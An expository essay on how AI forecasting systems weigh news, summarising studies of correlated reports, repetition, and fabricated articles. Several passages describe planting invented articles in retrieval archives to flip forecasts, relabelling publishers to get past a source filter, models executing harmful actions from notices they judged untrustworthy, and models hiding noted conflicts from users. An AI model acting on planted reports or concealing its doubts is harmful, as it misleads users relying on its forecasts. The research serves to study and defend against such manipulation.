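Someone who can't check a report can still ask how often its source has been right and whether anyone else has independently found the same thing. Both answers affect the likelihood ratio. Suppose a forecaster gives a ban on mineral exports a 30% chance, and a newspaper reports that the ban is coming. If the newspaper gets such questions right 90% of the time, whichever way they turn out, the ratio is 0.90/0.10 = 9 and the forecast should rise to 79%. If it gets them right 65% of the time, the ratio is about 1.9 and the forecast should rise only to 44%. If it gets them right half the time, the ratio is 1 and the forecast should stay at 30%.

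Suppose a second newspaper, also right 65% of the time, reports the same thing. As with the rewritten story about the decree, its report is new evidence only if the second newspaper made its own enquiries.

Two independent reports: (0.65 / 0.35)² ≈ 3.4, so the forecast should be 60%

One report printed twice: 0.65 / 0.35 ≈ 1.9, so the forecast should be 44%

A copy can be worth slightly more than nothing, for example if the second editor sometimes checks a story before reprinting it.

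Many pairs of reports fall between these two cases, as when two journalists phone the same official and write separate stories. Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, calculate how much evidence a second report adds when it partly depends on the first. They measure dependence by the correlation between one report being right and the other being right. For the export ban, their values give the following forecasts.

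| Correlation between the reports | Likelihood ratio of the second report | Forecast after both |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 1.86 | 60% |
| 0.3 | 1.39 | 52% |
| 0.6 | 1.16 | 48% |
| 1 (a copy) | 1 | 44% |

A correlation of 0.3 removes almost half of what the second report would otherwise add to the log-odds. A third report that agrees with the other two then adds only 18% as much as an independent one.

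To apply this to news, a forecaster has to know where each report came from, which may not be clear from the text. *LaunderBench* (2026) separates testimony, which comes from a source that established the fact directly, from hearsay, which passed through someone who didn't. The words "X told me" can describe either. A forecaster that mistakes a relayed story for a new observation counts the same evidence twice. *Provenance-Aware Belief Updating in Human-AI Feedback Loops* (2026) points out that the opposite mistake, treating a new observation as a relayed story, throws evidence away.

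### The publisher's name

Lu and Zhang (2026), in *The Corroboration Illusion*, tested whether a publisher's name affects forecasts. They built forecasters on open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, following the same steps as Halawi and colleagues' system. For each of 500 resolved questions from ForecastBench, a language model wrote five news articles supporting a yes, which Lu and Zhang added to an archive of 17.4 million real articles. They then changed only the publisher's label. The articles raised forecasts by an average of 21.5 points when labelled as from a major wire service, 21.2 when labelled as from an obscure site and 21.4 when labelled as from an outlet common in the archive.

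They conclude that the forecaster ignores the publisher, but it may never have seen the publisher's name. Their published prompts include the article but have no field for its publisher. The forecaster reads only a bullet-point summary, and the model that writes the summary isn't instructed to name the outlet. If the forecaster never received the name, all three runs were the same experiment, and chance would easily produce differences of 0.3 points. That would still be a fault in the system, but its designers could fix it by passing the name along.

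A filter outside the model did use the publisher labels. When it admitted only the archive's 2,000 most common publishers, articles labelled as coming from obscure sites had no effect. Relabelling the same articles with names on the list restored the full effect, so the filter's effectiveness depends on how well the system can verify who published an article.

The earlier paper *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?* found that adding scientific references to a web page didn't make it more persuasive to models from 2024, but adding a line at the top saying the page was about the question did. The models saw no web addresses or publication dates, so this experiment also shows little about how they would have treated a publisher they recognised.

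In *Information Discernment in Large Language Models*, Ashkinaze, Kurek and colleagues (2026) asked 13 models questions with numerical answers, such as a country's ratio of pupils to teachers in a given year, and then told them that a named news site had given a different figure. The 132 sites ranged from reliable to unreliable, according to combined expert ratings, and from obscure to popular. If models trusted reliable sites more, they should have changed their answers more when a reliable site disagreed with them.

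A site's reliability and popularity were almost unrelated to how much the models changed their estimates. The correlation with the size of the change was 0.03 for reliability and 0.07 for popularity, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Questions with very large numbers as answers could have blurred these correlations, but comparing sites within each question gave a similar result. The more reliable of two sites produced the larger change only 51% or 52% of the time. Larger and newer models were better at accepting figures that would bring their estimates closer to the truth, but no better at distinguishing between sources.

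The models could partly distinguish reliable sites from unreliable ones. When Ashkinaze and colleagues told them to rate a site before answering, their ratings had a correlation of 0.41 with the expert ratings. The correlation between expert-rated reliability and the size of the change also rose, but only to 0.09, so the models apparently made little use of their own ratings.

Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, found much clearer preferences when sources contradicted each other. They showed 13 open models two tables that gave different details, such as a birth date, for the same fictional person, building or company. They then measured how the probability of each answer changed when they attributed the tables to invented sources. The models generally favoured government agencies, then newspapers, then private individuals and social media users. They also favoured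 newspapers with larger circulations and users with more followers.

The two studies are compatible. A model can prefer a civil registry to an anonymous account when the two disagree and still make little distinction between a careful news site and a careless one. Telling news sites apart matters more for forecasting, because most of what a retrieval system finds comes from them. A general preference for institutions also isn't always right, since a ministry may know better than anyone whether it is about to ban exports and have the strongest reason to deny it.

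### The same claim twice

Repetition reversed the preference for institutions. Schuster and colleagues set a government agency's claim against a social media claim, which they presented in three ways.

| How the social media claim appeared | Average change in preference |
|---|---|
| Two users, one table each | 33.9 points |
| Two users, both named on a single table | 6.2 points |
| One user, the same table shown twice | 30.0 points |

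Two users who agree may deserve more trust than one if they are independent. Repeating one user's table adds no information, so it should not increase trust. Yet showing the table twice had about five times the effect of naming a second user on it, and was enough to make the models favor it over the government source. People make a similar mistake, known as the illusory truth effect, when they judge a statement to be more accurate because they have seen it before.

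Telling the models that "simple repetition of information should not influence your choice" reduced the effect of repetition but usually didn't restore their original preferences. Additional training worked better. In one small model, training combined with a prompt about credibility reduced the effect by 78% to 79%. However, these models had to answer immediately, without reasoning, and the largest was an older-generation model with 72 billion parameters. A system could also delete duplicate tables before passing the input to the model.

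News is harder to clean up in this way, because a second outlet usually rewrites the story and may add a useful detail. *Recognizing Study Lineage Is Not Enough* (2026) examined a similar problem in medicine, where several papers may report on one clinical trial. It found that models gave too much credit to papers from the same trial even when they could recognise the shared origin. Medical reviewers usually link the papers, keep what is useful in each, and count the trial once. The equivalent for news would be to group articles by the event or official statement behind them.

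There is evidence that models discount later reports. If a model counted every report in full, each one would move its forecast equally far in log-odds. In Lu and Zhang's experiment, one invented article raised forecasts by about 13 points, five by 21.5 and ten by 27. Kawada and Kellis (2026), in *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, also found that repeated evidence moved twelve models by less than the sum of its separate effects. These results don't show that the models recognised that the reports had a common origin, because discounting every additional article, whether a copy or independent confirmation, would produce the same pattern.

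### Coverage as a reason to say yes

The number of articles about an event can act as rhetoric even if none of them favours an outcome. A forecasting system searches for news about an export ban because someone has asked about one, so it will probably find some whether or not the ban is coming. Suppose, for illustration, that it finds several articles in 60% of cases where such a ban follows and 50% of cases where none does. The likelihood ratio is then 1.2, which would move a forecast only from 15% to 17%.

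As a neutral control to measure the effect of coverage, Lu and Zhang gave each forecaster five articles per question that were meant to give equal weight to both outcomes. The articles raised the average forecast by 2.9 points for a forecaster based on Hermes, a version of Llama, and by 3.6 and 7.0 points for two based on Qwen. The forecasts were already too high, averaging between 39% and 49% when only 15% of the questions resolved yes, and all three Brier scores got worse.

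Some of the rise may have been a response to what the articles reported. One question asked whether Tether, a company that issues a digital currency, would become insolvent in 2025. The neutral article described subpoenas from two regulators and an earlier shortfall of nearly $1 billion in the company's reserves. Anyone who believed the article should have thought insolvency more likely. An even-handed article about an unlikely event can also mislead a model that takes equal space for both sides to mean equal chances.

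The forecasters' estimates also rose when they read real news. The basic Qwen forecaster's average estimate across all 500 questions was 33% without retrieval and 49% with it. By the martingale property, reading news should leave the average about the same unless it was too low to begin with. The 33% average was already more than twice the share of questions that resolved yes.

The articles contained useful information. After reading them, the forecaster was slightly better at giving higher probabilities to events that happened than to those that didn't. But it raised its forecasts so much overall that its Brier score worsened from 0.159 to 0.250, no better than answering 50% every time.

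Lu and Zhang also report that average forecasts rose with the number of articles retrieved, from 20% with none to 46% with three to five. This is weaker evidence, because they didn't assign the number of articles at random. Questions that attract more coverage may concern events that a model would consider more likely anyway. They don't specify which forecaster produced these averages. But the basic Qwen forecaster averaged 33% without retrieval, which suggests that the questions with no articles may have been unusual.

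One of the Qwen forecasters had a stricter filter for relevant articles and a prompt that warned that news coverage of a possibility "is not evidence that it will happen". Its average forecast was 39%, compared with 49% for the basic version, and its Brier score was 0.184. Yet neutral articles raised its forecasts more than those of any other forecaster. The warning may have made it more cautious about everything without helping it recognise articles that favoured neither side. Forecasting from one article at a time and taking the median also reduced the upward drift.

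All these forecasters did poorly. Giving 15% for every question, the share that resolved yes, would have scored 0.127, and market prices scored 0.074. A system that rivals superforecasters can't be making errors this large on most questions. News also didn't make GPT-5 less accurate in Karkar and Chopra's small test. The best models of late 2026 may still drift upwards by a point or two when they read neutral coverage, and giving them Lu and Zhang's neutral articles would be an easy way to test this.

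### Where larger models do better

When a prompt explains exactly how reports depend on each other, the strongest models do the arithmetic almost perfectly. Shao and colleagues gave models three reports from each of two sources and told them how reliable the reports were and how strongly reports from the same source were correlated. Claude Opus 5.5 came within 0.1 percentage points of the correct probability in 2,974 of 2,976 cases, and GPT-6.1 Sol did so in 2,975.

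Smaller models from the same companies did much worse. When all three reports from a source were effectively copies, Claude Haiku 5.5 gave them the weight of 2.9 independent reports instead of one. GPT-6 Luna tended to stay near its prior regardless of the reports. Size may not fully explain the gap, because Opus and Sol could reason before answering, while the researchers ran Haiku and Luna with reasoning turned off.

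News articles rarely state how correlated their reports are. When Shao and colleagues replaced the numbers with a verbal description of how dependent the reports were, Opus matched the exact answer in 319 of 998 cases and Sol in 435. Nobody could recover the exact figure from the description, so the misses aren't necessarily mistakes. The drop shows that the near-perfect results depended on information that a forecaster reading the news will rarely have.

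Zhang, Jiang and Lu (2026), in *What Counts as Evidence?*, came closer to the problem of judging sources from text. In their scenarios, two sources disagreed about a fact. One had been right in seven of its last eight reports and the other in four. Eight reports are a small sample, but someone who began by thinking every level of accuracy equally likely should now expect the sources to be right 80% and 50% of the time, which gives likelihood ratios of 4 and 1. If the sources differ in no other way, a model that has to choose between them should always side with the one with the better record. The researchers swapped the two records and measured how much the models' choices changed, on a scale from 0 for a model that ignored the records to 100 for one that always followed the better record. They also varied whether the reports came from the same original observation or from separate ones.

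| Model | Identified the better record | Effect of swapping the records | Effect of separate origins |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 100% | 100 points | 0.7 points |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 100% | 88.3 points | 26.9 points |
| Grok 4.3 | 100% | 73.0 points | 18.3 points |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 98.8% | 33.0 points | 55.0 points |
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 6.3 points | 70.2 points |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 99.5% | 0 points | 0.4 points |

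Nearly all these models could identify the source with the better record, but several barely used that record when choosing which source to believe. GPT-6 Sol used it every time, a large improvement on GPT-5.4. GPT-6 Sol's low figure for separate origins is harder to interpret, because new information changes a forced choice only if it is strong enough to make the model switch options. In a simpler comparison between two speakers who relied on the same observation and two who each relied on their own, the effect on GPT-6 Sol was 42.3 points.

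Some mid-sized models can also tell repetition from confirmation when the text spells out where each report came from. Repeating a report changed Qwen3.5-27B's choices by 2.0 points, and having another speaker pass it on changed them by 5.7, but giving that speaker a separate observation changed them by 58.7. This is nearly the reverse of what Schuster and colleagues found, perhaps because the model is newer or because the scenarios describe the origins so explicitly. Qwen3.5-27B almost ignored the sources' records. Swapping them had an effect of 1 point, which rose to 64 when Zhang and colleagues restated the facts about each source and added a rule for weighing them.

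Telling a model to ignore repeated reports can make its estimates worse if it already counts them correctly. Shao and colleagues told models to use only the earliest report from each source. When the later reports were copies, this reduced Haiku's average squared error from 0.031 to 0.001. When reports from the same source were independent, it raised the error of Opus and Sol from almost nothing to 0.044, because both models followed the instruction and discarded good evidence.

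## Plausible reports the model cannot check

A forecaster often has to respond to the first report of an event, before anyone else has confirmed it and with no known facts to check it against. Zhang and Stadie's *One Fabrication Is Enough* (November 2026), the most thorough study of how models respond to such reports, gave forecasters articles about events that never happened and measured how their forecasts changed.

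The researchers used 183 questions about share prices, such as how far a company's shares would move over five days, and 308 prediction-market questions about sports, politics and economic releases. A system first answered each question using real news from the previous two weeks. It then answered again with one invented article among the passages it read. The article reported an event that favoured an outcome the researchers had chosen in advance. On the prediction-market questions, this was usually the outcome traders thought less likely. The five models were GPT-5.6, Gemini 3.7 Flash, GLM-5.3 Flash, Grok 4.20 and Claude Sonnet 5, though not every test used all five.

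The main measure is the proportion of forecasts opposing the article that reversed to its side. A share-price forecast reverses when it switches between a rise and a fall, and a market-question forecast reverses when it crosses 50%. The researchers also counted changed decisions, which include cases where a share-price forecast became large enough to act on or became too small.

| | Stock questions | Market questions |
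|---|---|---|
| Opposing forecasts reversed, invented article in view | 82% | 74% |
| Opposing forecasts reversed, no invented article in view | 17% | 5% |
| Decisions changed by the invented article | 64% | 52% |
| Decisions changed by a genuine article in the same place | 22% | 17% |

All the models followed the articles most of the time, with reversal rates of 75% to 97% on stocks and 73% to 77% on market questions. Political forecasts reversed most often (88%) and sports forecasts least (51%). Average accuracy barely changed because the articles happened to favour the right outcome about half the time.

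Zhang and Stadie also rebuilt two leading forecasting systems, Bridgewater's AIA Forecaster and xAI's ForecastBench entry, from their published descriptions. When shown the article, the first system reversed 54% of the stock forecasts that had opposed it, and the second reversed 93%. Most of that difference came from the underlying model. When the researchers put Grok 4.20, the model in xAI's system, into the AIA design, the reversal rate rose to 96%. Averaging ten agents did little to prevent reversals, since all ten had read the same article.

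When the two systems searched for themselves, they found the invented article in about nine runs out of ten. One then reversed 33% of the stock forecasts that had disagreed with the article, and the other reversed 41%. Some of those reversals were noise, because a simpler system reversed 20% of the time when it hadn't found the article. The archives held only about 3,000 to 4,500 passages each, so systems that search the whole web may find such an article more often or less often.

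### What a reversal shows

In one run, the rebuilt xAI system predicted that Disney's shares would rise 1.4% over five days. After it found an invented report that a regulator had fined the company $2.5 billion, it predicted a 2.4% fall. That forecast would have been sensible if the fine had been real. The system's mistake, if it made one, was underestimating the chance that the report was false.

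A forecaster who does allow for that chance may still reverse. Suppose a market question stands at 30%, a report would raise it to 90% if true, and an invented report should leave it at 30%. If the report is true with probability t:

Forecast = 0.9 × t + 0.3 × (1 − t)

This passes 50% once t is more than one third. Someone who thinks the report is probably false can therefore be right to move their estimate past 50%, so a high reversal rate doesn't prove that the models trusted the articles too much.

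That depends on how likely such a report is to be false. Suppose 1% of the articles a system finds are invented. As with the signed decree, a dramatic report has a higher than 1% chance of being false, because real events of its kind are rare. If one genuine article in 1,000 and one invented article in ten report something this dramatic, then 100,000 articles will include 99 genuine reports of this kind and 100 invented ones. The report is about as likely to be false as true, so the forecast should be 60%.

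A forecaster also needs to check whether other outlets have the story, because a lack of other coverage is evidence against it. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a real event of this size would appear elsewhere 95% of the time, and a search finds no other mention of it. The probability that the report is true then drops from 50% to about 5%, and the forecast should go back down to 33%. The inference is weaker in the first minutes after an event, before other outlets have had time to write about it.

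The models' written reasoning is better evidence than the reversal rates that the models made little allowance for a report being false. In the simplest systems, which search once and forecast once, the models gave the invented event as a reason for 95% of their forecasts and expressed any doubt that it had happened in only 6%, although the prompt had warned that evidence "may be incomplete or unreliable". A model could still have lowered its forecast without explaining why. The percentages also depend on another model's classification of the reasoning, and one of the researchers checked a sample of it.

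The supervisor in the rebuilt AIA Forecaster did better at flagging uncorroborated reports. In 29% of its runs, it wrote that the event had a single source or was missing from other coverage. But the system replaced the agents' average with the supervisor's forecast only when the supervisor's confidence was high, which happened in 10 of 300 runs. In the other 290, the system used the agents' average regardless of any doubt the supervisor had recorded.

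A forecaster can also go wrong by treating deliberate inventions like honest mistakes. Suppose a newspaper that is right 90% of the time reports which of 11 ministers will resign. If its mistakes fall evenly on the other ten names, it names any particular wrong minister only 1% of the time, so a report naming a minister has a likelihood ratio of 0.90/0.01 = 90 for that minister over any other. If the errors instead all come from someone who plants the same name in 10% of reports, whatever the truth, the ratio for that name is only 1/0.10 = 10. In Kawada and Kellis's general formula for a rational reader, the update depends on both how often the source is wrong and how likely it was to make that particular error.

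### The comparison with genuine articles

The genuine articles, which controlled for the effect of adding any new text, changed far fewer decisions than the invented ones. In the market tests, about 7% of decisions changed even when the model saw no invented article. Subtracting that 7% leaves roughly 10 percentage points for the genuine articles and 45 for the invented ones. On stocks, the typical forecast moved by 0.2 percentage points after a genuine article and by 1.0 after an invented one.

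Zhang and Stadie conclude that about a third of the effect comes from adding a document and the rest from the invented claim. That seems right, but it doesn't mean the models gave more weight to false news than to equally relevant true news. The genuine articles were ones that the systems' searches had not selected, and they accompanied different questions. Nobody matched them to the invented articles for how much they should change a forecast, and the invented articles reported exactly the kind of event that would change the answer.

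Most genuine news about a company should barely change an estimate of its value. For *Frontier Financial Judgement* (Harris, 2026), professional analysts wrote 82 fictional company developments and labelled how much each should affect the company's value. In one, a finance chief warns that profit margins may vary by half a percentage point. The company had already said this, so the estimate should not change. In another, a company changes its profit forecast from "around 20%" to "up to 20%", which makes 20% the maximum instead of the target.

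The agents Harris tested also assessed real articles and older company documents placed around each fictional one. GPT-5.6 Sol rated about 1% of this material as new and important, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 rated about 32% that way. The analysts had not labelled these items individually, so some may have mattered. But all the agents saw the same material, so they can't all have been right.

The small response to genuine articles may therefore be a good sign, since it suggests that the models respond to what an article reports and not just to its arrival. The invented articles also had less influence on longer forecasts. On a separate set of ForecastBench stock questions, they reversed 72% of opposing forecasts for the next seven days and 54% of those for the next 30. One might expect this difference, since other news has more time to affect the outcome over 30 days.

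A fairer comparison would use genuine reports of equally important events. A model that could tell genuine reports from false ones should respond more to the genuine ones. If it responded equally to both, it either couldn't tell them apart or didn't use the difference.

### Asking the model whether a report is real

The researchers directly tested whether four of the models could tell invented passages from real ones. They showed each model 975 passages one at a time, one in five of them from an invented article, and asked whether each was fabricated. The last column of the table shows what share of flagged passages would actually be invented if only 1% of all the passages were.

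| Model | Invented passages flagged | Genuine passages flagged | Chance that a flagged passage is invented |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 92% | 20% | 4.5% |
| GPT-5.6 | 100% | 42% | 2.4% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 100% | 53% | 1.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 100% | 68% | 1.5% |
| All four | 98% | 46% | 2.1% |

The models caught nearly every invention, but they also flagged almost half the real news. If 1% of 10,000 passages were invented, the models would flag 98 of the 100 invented passages and about 4,550 (46%) of the 9,900 genuine ones. A flag would therefore raise the chance that a passage is invented from 1% to only about 2%, and a system that dropped every flagged passage would lose almost half of its real news.

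The absence of a flag is more informative, lowering the chance that a report was invented from 1% to about 0.04%. A flag is also more useful when there is already reason for suspicion. If a report is as likely to be false as true, as in the earlier example of a dramatic event, a flag raises the chance that it is false to 68%. That assumes the models flag dramatic true stories no more often than other true stories, which the test doesn't establish.

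How far to trust a report depends heavily on how common false ones are. Pham Van and Tran (2026) prove in *Don't Pick a Winner* that no fixed rule for resolving conflicts between a text and a model's own knowledge can do best at every error rate. Suppose a system gains a point for a right answer, loses one for a wrong answer and gets nothing for declining to answer. If it always follows the text, it averages 0.90 points when texts are right 95% of the time, but −0.20 when they are right 40% of the time, which is worse than declining every time. In their tests with one Qwen model, the methods that did best on correct texts scored 64 to 72 out of a possible 100 on those texts, but between −57 and −74 on wrong ones.

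Zhang and Stadie put an invented article into every test question, so a forecaster that does well on an ordinary day by trusting the news will do badly on their test. A model can't tell from one article how often articles are invented, so someone has to estimate that rate from experience.

The models did better when they were told that exactly one of five passages was invented. They picked it 94% of the time, compared with 20% by chance, so they evidently have some ability to recognise inventions. But comparing five passages is easier than judging one alone, and the invented passage may have stood out because it addressed the question so directly.

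The yes-or-no format probably added to the false alarms, because the right answer was often "I can't tell". *LiveFact* (2026), a test of fake-news detection, includes "ambiguous" as an answer. When it limited the evidence to what was available before an event, "ambiguous" was the correct label for 3,533 of 4,222 claims. But even the leading models often chose "ambiguous" when there was enough evidence to call a claim false.

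Much of the problem seems to be that the news is new. *Are LLMs More Skeptical of Entertainment News?* (Lai, 2026) tested models on 379 genuine older articles about subjects such as politics and crime. GPT-5.2 called 12% of them fake and DeepSeek-V3.2 called 7% fake, while Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash made very few such errors. The articles, prompts and models differed from Zhang and Stadie's, so we can't attribute the whole gap between these figures and 46% to the age of the news. But *RealFactBench* (2025) found a similar drop within a single model, GPT-4o, which is now very old. Its accuracy fell from 70% on older claims to 49% on claims from after its training.

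A model may also judge the same article differently when asked again. Lai asked DeepSeek-V3.2 again about 249 genuine entertainment stories that it had called fake. The model changed its answer on 94 of them, even though its settings were meant to minimise randomness.

Distrusting unfamiliar news can be as harmful as believing false news. CJR's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don’t They?* (2026) reports that ChatGPT answered "That didn't happen" when asked about the American capture of the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro, hours after it happened. Perplexity suggested that such claims probably came from misinformation. Two days later, ChatGPT searched the web and answered the same question correctly. A forecaster that rejected the first reports would have missed a major event.

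Searching helps most when someone has already investigated a claim. Huo (2026), in *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda*, reports that popular chatbots mostly debunked false stories spread by China, Iran and Russia, although the AI summaries above search results did worse. A new false report about a company or a minister is harder to detect because there may be no correction to find yet.

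### Noticing a conflict without acting on it

In another experiment, Zhang and Stadie gave models two invented articles that pointed in opposite directions. In one case, one article reported a large supply contract for the chipmaker Texas Instruments and the other reported a government lawsuit against it. With neither article, the model forecast that the shares would rise 0.6% over five days. It forecast a 4.0% rise when the contract was listed first and a 6.5% fall when the lawsuit was listed first.

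The two versions contain the same evidence and should lead to nearly the same forecast. According to the prompt, the most relevant passages came first, which might justify a small difference but not one of more than 10 points. Order usually had a smaller effect. Across 41 stock questions, forecasts followed one of the two articles 44% of the time when it came first and 35% when it came second.

The forecasts became larger when the models read two opposing invented articles, although two such reports should roughly cancel out if they are about equally strong, leaving the forecast near where it began. The share of forecasts predicting a move big enough to act on rose from 32% without invented articles to 69% with both, almost exactly the same as with one. Of the models' written explanations, 83% mentioned the conflict, but none of the 614 hedged on whether the shares would rise or fall.

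"Confident" here means that the model predicted a large move, not that it gave a high probability. The models had to return a single number. A model that considered a 4% rise and a 4% fall equally likely should have answered zero, but it may have answered with one of them instead. The experiment shows that the models picked a side, but the researchers would have had to ask for the probability of a rise to learn how sure they were.

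*When Evidence Conflicts* (2026) measured how certain models were when they answered biomedical questions using one document or two that disagreed. Adding an incorrect document to a correct one made the models less certain on average, as it should. But when a correct document was placed ahead of an incorrect one, four models became more certain than they had been with the incorrect document alone, even though their evidence now conflicted. Their certainty seemed to depend more on which document they followed than on whether the two agreed.

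Models sometimes fail to act on their doubts even when they can check a claim. Kawada and Kellis tested models on problems whose answers the models could check themselves, such as logic puzzles. The models rejected wrong answers when asked to judge them. But when they received those same answers from an outside source while solving the problem, they adopted them in 93% to 100% of cases on some logic tasks. If this carries over to forecasting, giving a model better ways to verify news won't be enough unless the result also affects its forecast.

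Acknowledging contradictory evidence doesn't necessarily lead to safer advice, either. Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Is Not Resolving*, gave small and mid-sized open models misleading documents about subjects such as health and finance. Qwen2.5-7B acknowledged contradictions in 51% of its responses and gave advice rated dangerous 67% of the time. Mistral-7B acknowledged them in only 12% and gave advice rated dangerous 18% of the time. These percentages are unreliable because the model used to rate the responses agreed poorly with human judges and greatly overstated the danger. A smaller check by people still supported the finding that acknowledging contradictions wasn't linked to safer advice.

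There is also evidence that noticing a conflict helps. In *Choosing a Side is not Enough* (2026), every prompt contained a document that conflicted with what the model knew, but only about a third of the responses pointed this out. Those that did were much more likely to keep the model's own answer. Pointing out a conflict may make a model more careful, or models may point out conflicts mainly when they are already sure of their answer. Some models noted the conflict in their reasoning but left it out of their explanation to the user.

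*Beyond Belief* (Kanaan, Lee and colleagues, 2026) can better separate cause from effect, because the researchers controlled when a model had to assess a report. They gave five models 196 false notices, such as fake payment requests, along with a user's instruction to act on them. In some runs, the model first had to rate how credible the notice was. Even then, the models carried out between 27% and 99% of the harmful actions requested in notices they had rated untrustworthy. This partly reflects obedience to the user, and a forecaster is under no such instruction. But having to give a rating reduced harmful actions by 15 percentage points on average. The rate fell from 48% to 29% for Gemini 3.6 Flash but stayed at 99% for Qwen3-14B.

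## Arguments from other forecasters and from users

An argument or opinion that reports no event can also move a forecast. Suppose a forecaster gives the ban on mineral exports a 30% chance, and a colleague who gives it 60% tries to change the forecaster's mind. How much the forecaster should change the estimate depends on why the two disagree.

The colleague may have new information. Suppose both started from a base rate of 20%, or odds of 0.25, and then read different, independent evidence. The forecaster's evidence multiplied the odds by 1.7 and the colleague's multiplied them by 6:

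Odds on all the evidence: 0.25 × 1.7 × 6 ≈ 2.6, or 72%

The right answer is then higher than either forecast. The colleague may instead have a better analysis of the same evidence, as in the earlier example of the parliamentary recess. The forecaster can check that analysis and redo the estimate without relying on the colleague's 60%. If the colleague offers neither facts nor reasons, the forecaster can only defer to the colleague's judgment. A forecast of about 45% would be sensible if the two are equally good forecasters and have read the same reports.

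Deferring to others is reasonable when they have a good record. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) describes the market or crowd price as the most powerful single input for market questions, even though a price comes without reasons. Someone's confidence alone is a much weaker reason to change an estimate. *SWAYed by False Premises* (2026) treats a change of answer as rational if it responds to new evidence or a compelling argument, and as a response to social pressure if the user has only expressed certainty.

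### Forecasters that read each other's reasoning

In *The Wisdom of Deliberating AI Crowds*, Schneider and Schramm (2025) tested whether AI forecasters become more accurate by reading each other's work. They used 202 yes-or-no questions from a Metaculus tournament for bots. Three models forecast each question independently, then saw each other's probabilities and reasons and could revise their own. Some groups combined GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and others were three copies of one model.

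The researchers also took background facts from Metaculus comments and divided them into three packets. In some runs every model received all three packets, and in others each model received a different one. The table shows the log loss of each group's median forecast. Log loss is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the forecast gave to what happened. Lower is better, and always forecasting 50% scores 0.69.

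| Group | Information | Before discussion | After discussion | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Different models | Separate | 0.475 | 0.453 | 0.18 |
| Different models | Shared | 0.501 | 0.481 | 0.017 |
| Same model | Separate | 0.517 | 0.525 | 0.72 |
| Same model | Shared | 0.525 | 0.545 | 0.14 |

Discussion improved the mixed groups' scores by about 4%, but the evidence for this is fairly weak. The researchers ran four tests without correcting for multiple comparisons, and the usual correction would require a p-value below 0.0125. The same-model groups' scores declined, but nearly all of that decline came from Gemini, and it could easily be due to chance.

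Pooling the packets doesn't explain the improvement, because the mixed groups gained almost the same amount whether their members had read separate packets or the same ones. The packets may not have contained much worth pooling, since models that received all three before the discussion were not significantly more accurate than models that received none. New information could still have contributed, because the three companies trained their models on different text and one model may have mentioned a fact that the others had missed.

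The models saw each other's reasons and probabilities together, so it is harder to tell whether the gain came from better analysis or from deference. Deference alone would often leave the group's median, and so its score, unchanged. If three models at 20%, 30% and 40% all move to their average, the median stays at 30%. But if they start at 20%, 30% and 70%, the median rises to 40%. Some of the gain might come from replacing a median with something closer to an average. The researchers could have checked this by scoring a plain average of the original forecasts. Showing some groups only the reasons and others only the probabilities would have been a more direct test.

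The lack of any gain among copies fits both explanations. A copy probably has the same blind spots, so its argument is unlikely to expose an oversight and its estimate adds little information. He and colleagues found that models stopped becoming more entrenched in their first view when they debated a copy of themselves, but the results above suggest that such a debate doesn't necessarily make a forecast more accurate.

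### Naming the decisive facts in advance

A forecaster that can say beforehand what would change its forecast has a way to test later arguments. If its forecast for the export ban is 30%, it might write that the president has a 25% chance of signing a decree this month, that a signing would raise its forecast to 60%, and that otherwise the forecast would fall to 20%. (Weighted by their probabilities, these average to 30%, as they should.) Suppose it then reads a persuasive essay and raises its forecast to 60%, although the president hasn't signed anything. The essay may have exposed a real oversight, but the forecaster should be able to name it. If it can't, the essay's rhetoric probably moved it.

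*Can LLMs Anticipate Their Cruxes?* (Reber, Reber and colleagues, 2026) tests a version of this ability. It defines a crux as a question that a model's separate forecasts answer differently and whose answer could have changed the conclusion. Models forecast 59 college basketball games nine times each and 15 Metaculus events about 30 times each. The researchers asked a model to predict the cruxes, then compared the finished forecasts in pairs to find the actual ones. For a game between Iowa State and Kentucky, one predicted crux was whether free throws would be decisive, while an actual crux was whether Iowa State had forced 23 turnovers in an earlier game.

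The researchers pooled up to 25 predicted and 25 actual cruxes for each game or event and grouped those that amounted to the same question. In basketball, 13.4% of the groups contained both predicted and actual cruxes, compared with 39.2% when they shuffled the labels. On Metaculus, the figures were 39.9% and 70.9%.

An overlap below chance means the two lists contained different kinds of questions. Vague predictions were only part of the reason, since asking for more specific ones narrowed the basketball gap by only about a third. But most of the models were small, and on Metaculus the model that predicted the cruxes hadn't seen the search results behind the forecasts.

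The definition also leaves out some of the facts that matter most when news arrives. If all 30 forecasts assume that the president hasn't signed a decree, the signing doesn't count as a crux, even though a report of it would change them all. The study therefore shows that models are bad at predicting where their own runs will differ, but it is weaker evidence about whether they can predict which news would change their forecasts.

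Dai, Piao and colleagues (2026) address that question more directly in *CruxBench* by using market prices. Eight models read up to ten articles about each of 293 Polymarket questions. For each question, they named a smaller one that should be settled within 30 days and affect the forecast. The researchers then compared the market price in the 24 hours before and after the smaller question was settled.

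Claude Opus 4.6 did best, with an average movement of 0.016 bits (bits here measure how much a probability changes), equivalent to a market rising from 50% to about 57%. The figure for a random moment was 0.007 bits, equivalent to a rise from 50% to about 55%. The largest movement in each period averaged 0.129 bits, equivalent to a rise from 50% to about 71%. Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 also beat random timing, but the other five models did not clearly beat it.

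Small differences in a question's wording could greatly change how far the market price moved when the question was resolved. One market asked whether any of the jewels stolen from the Louvre would be back by the end of the year. Claude Opus 4.6 asked whether French police would identify or arrest a suspect, and the price moved by 0.135 bits when they arrested two people. DeepSeek-V3.1 asked whether there would be an arrest and formal charges. The charges came four days later, after traders had already reacted to the arrests, and the price moved by only 0.002 bits.

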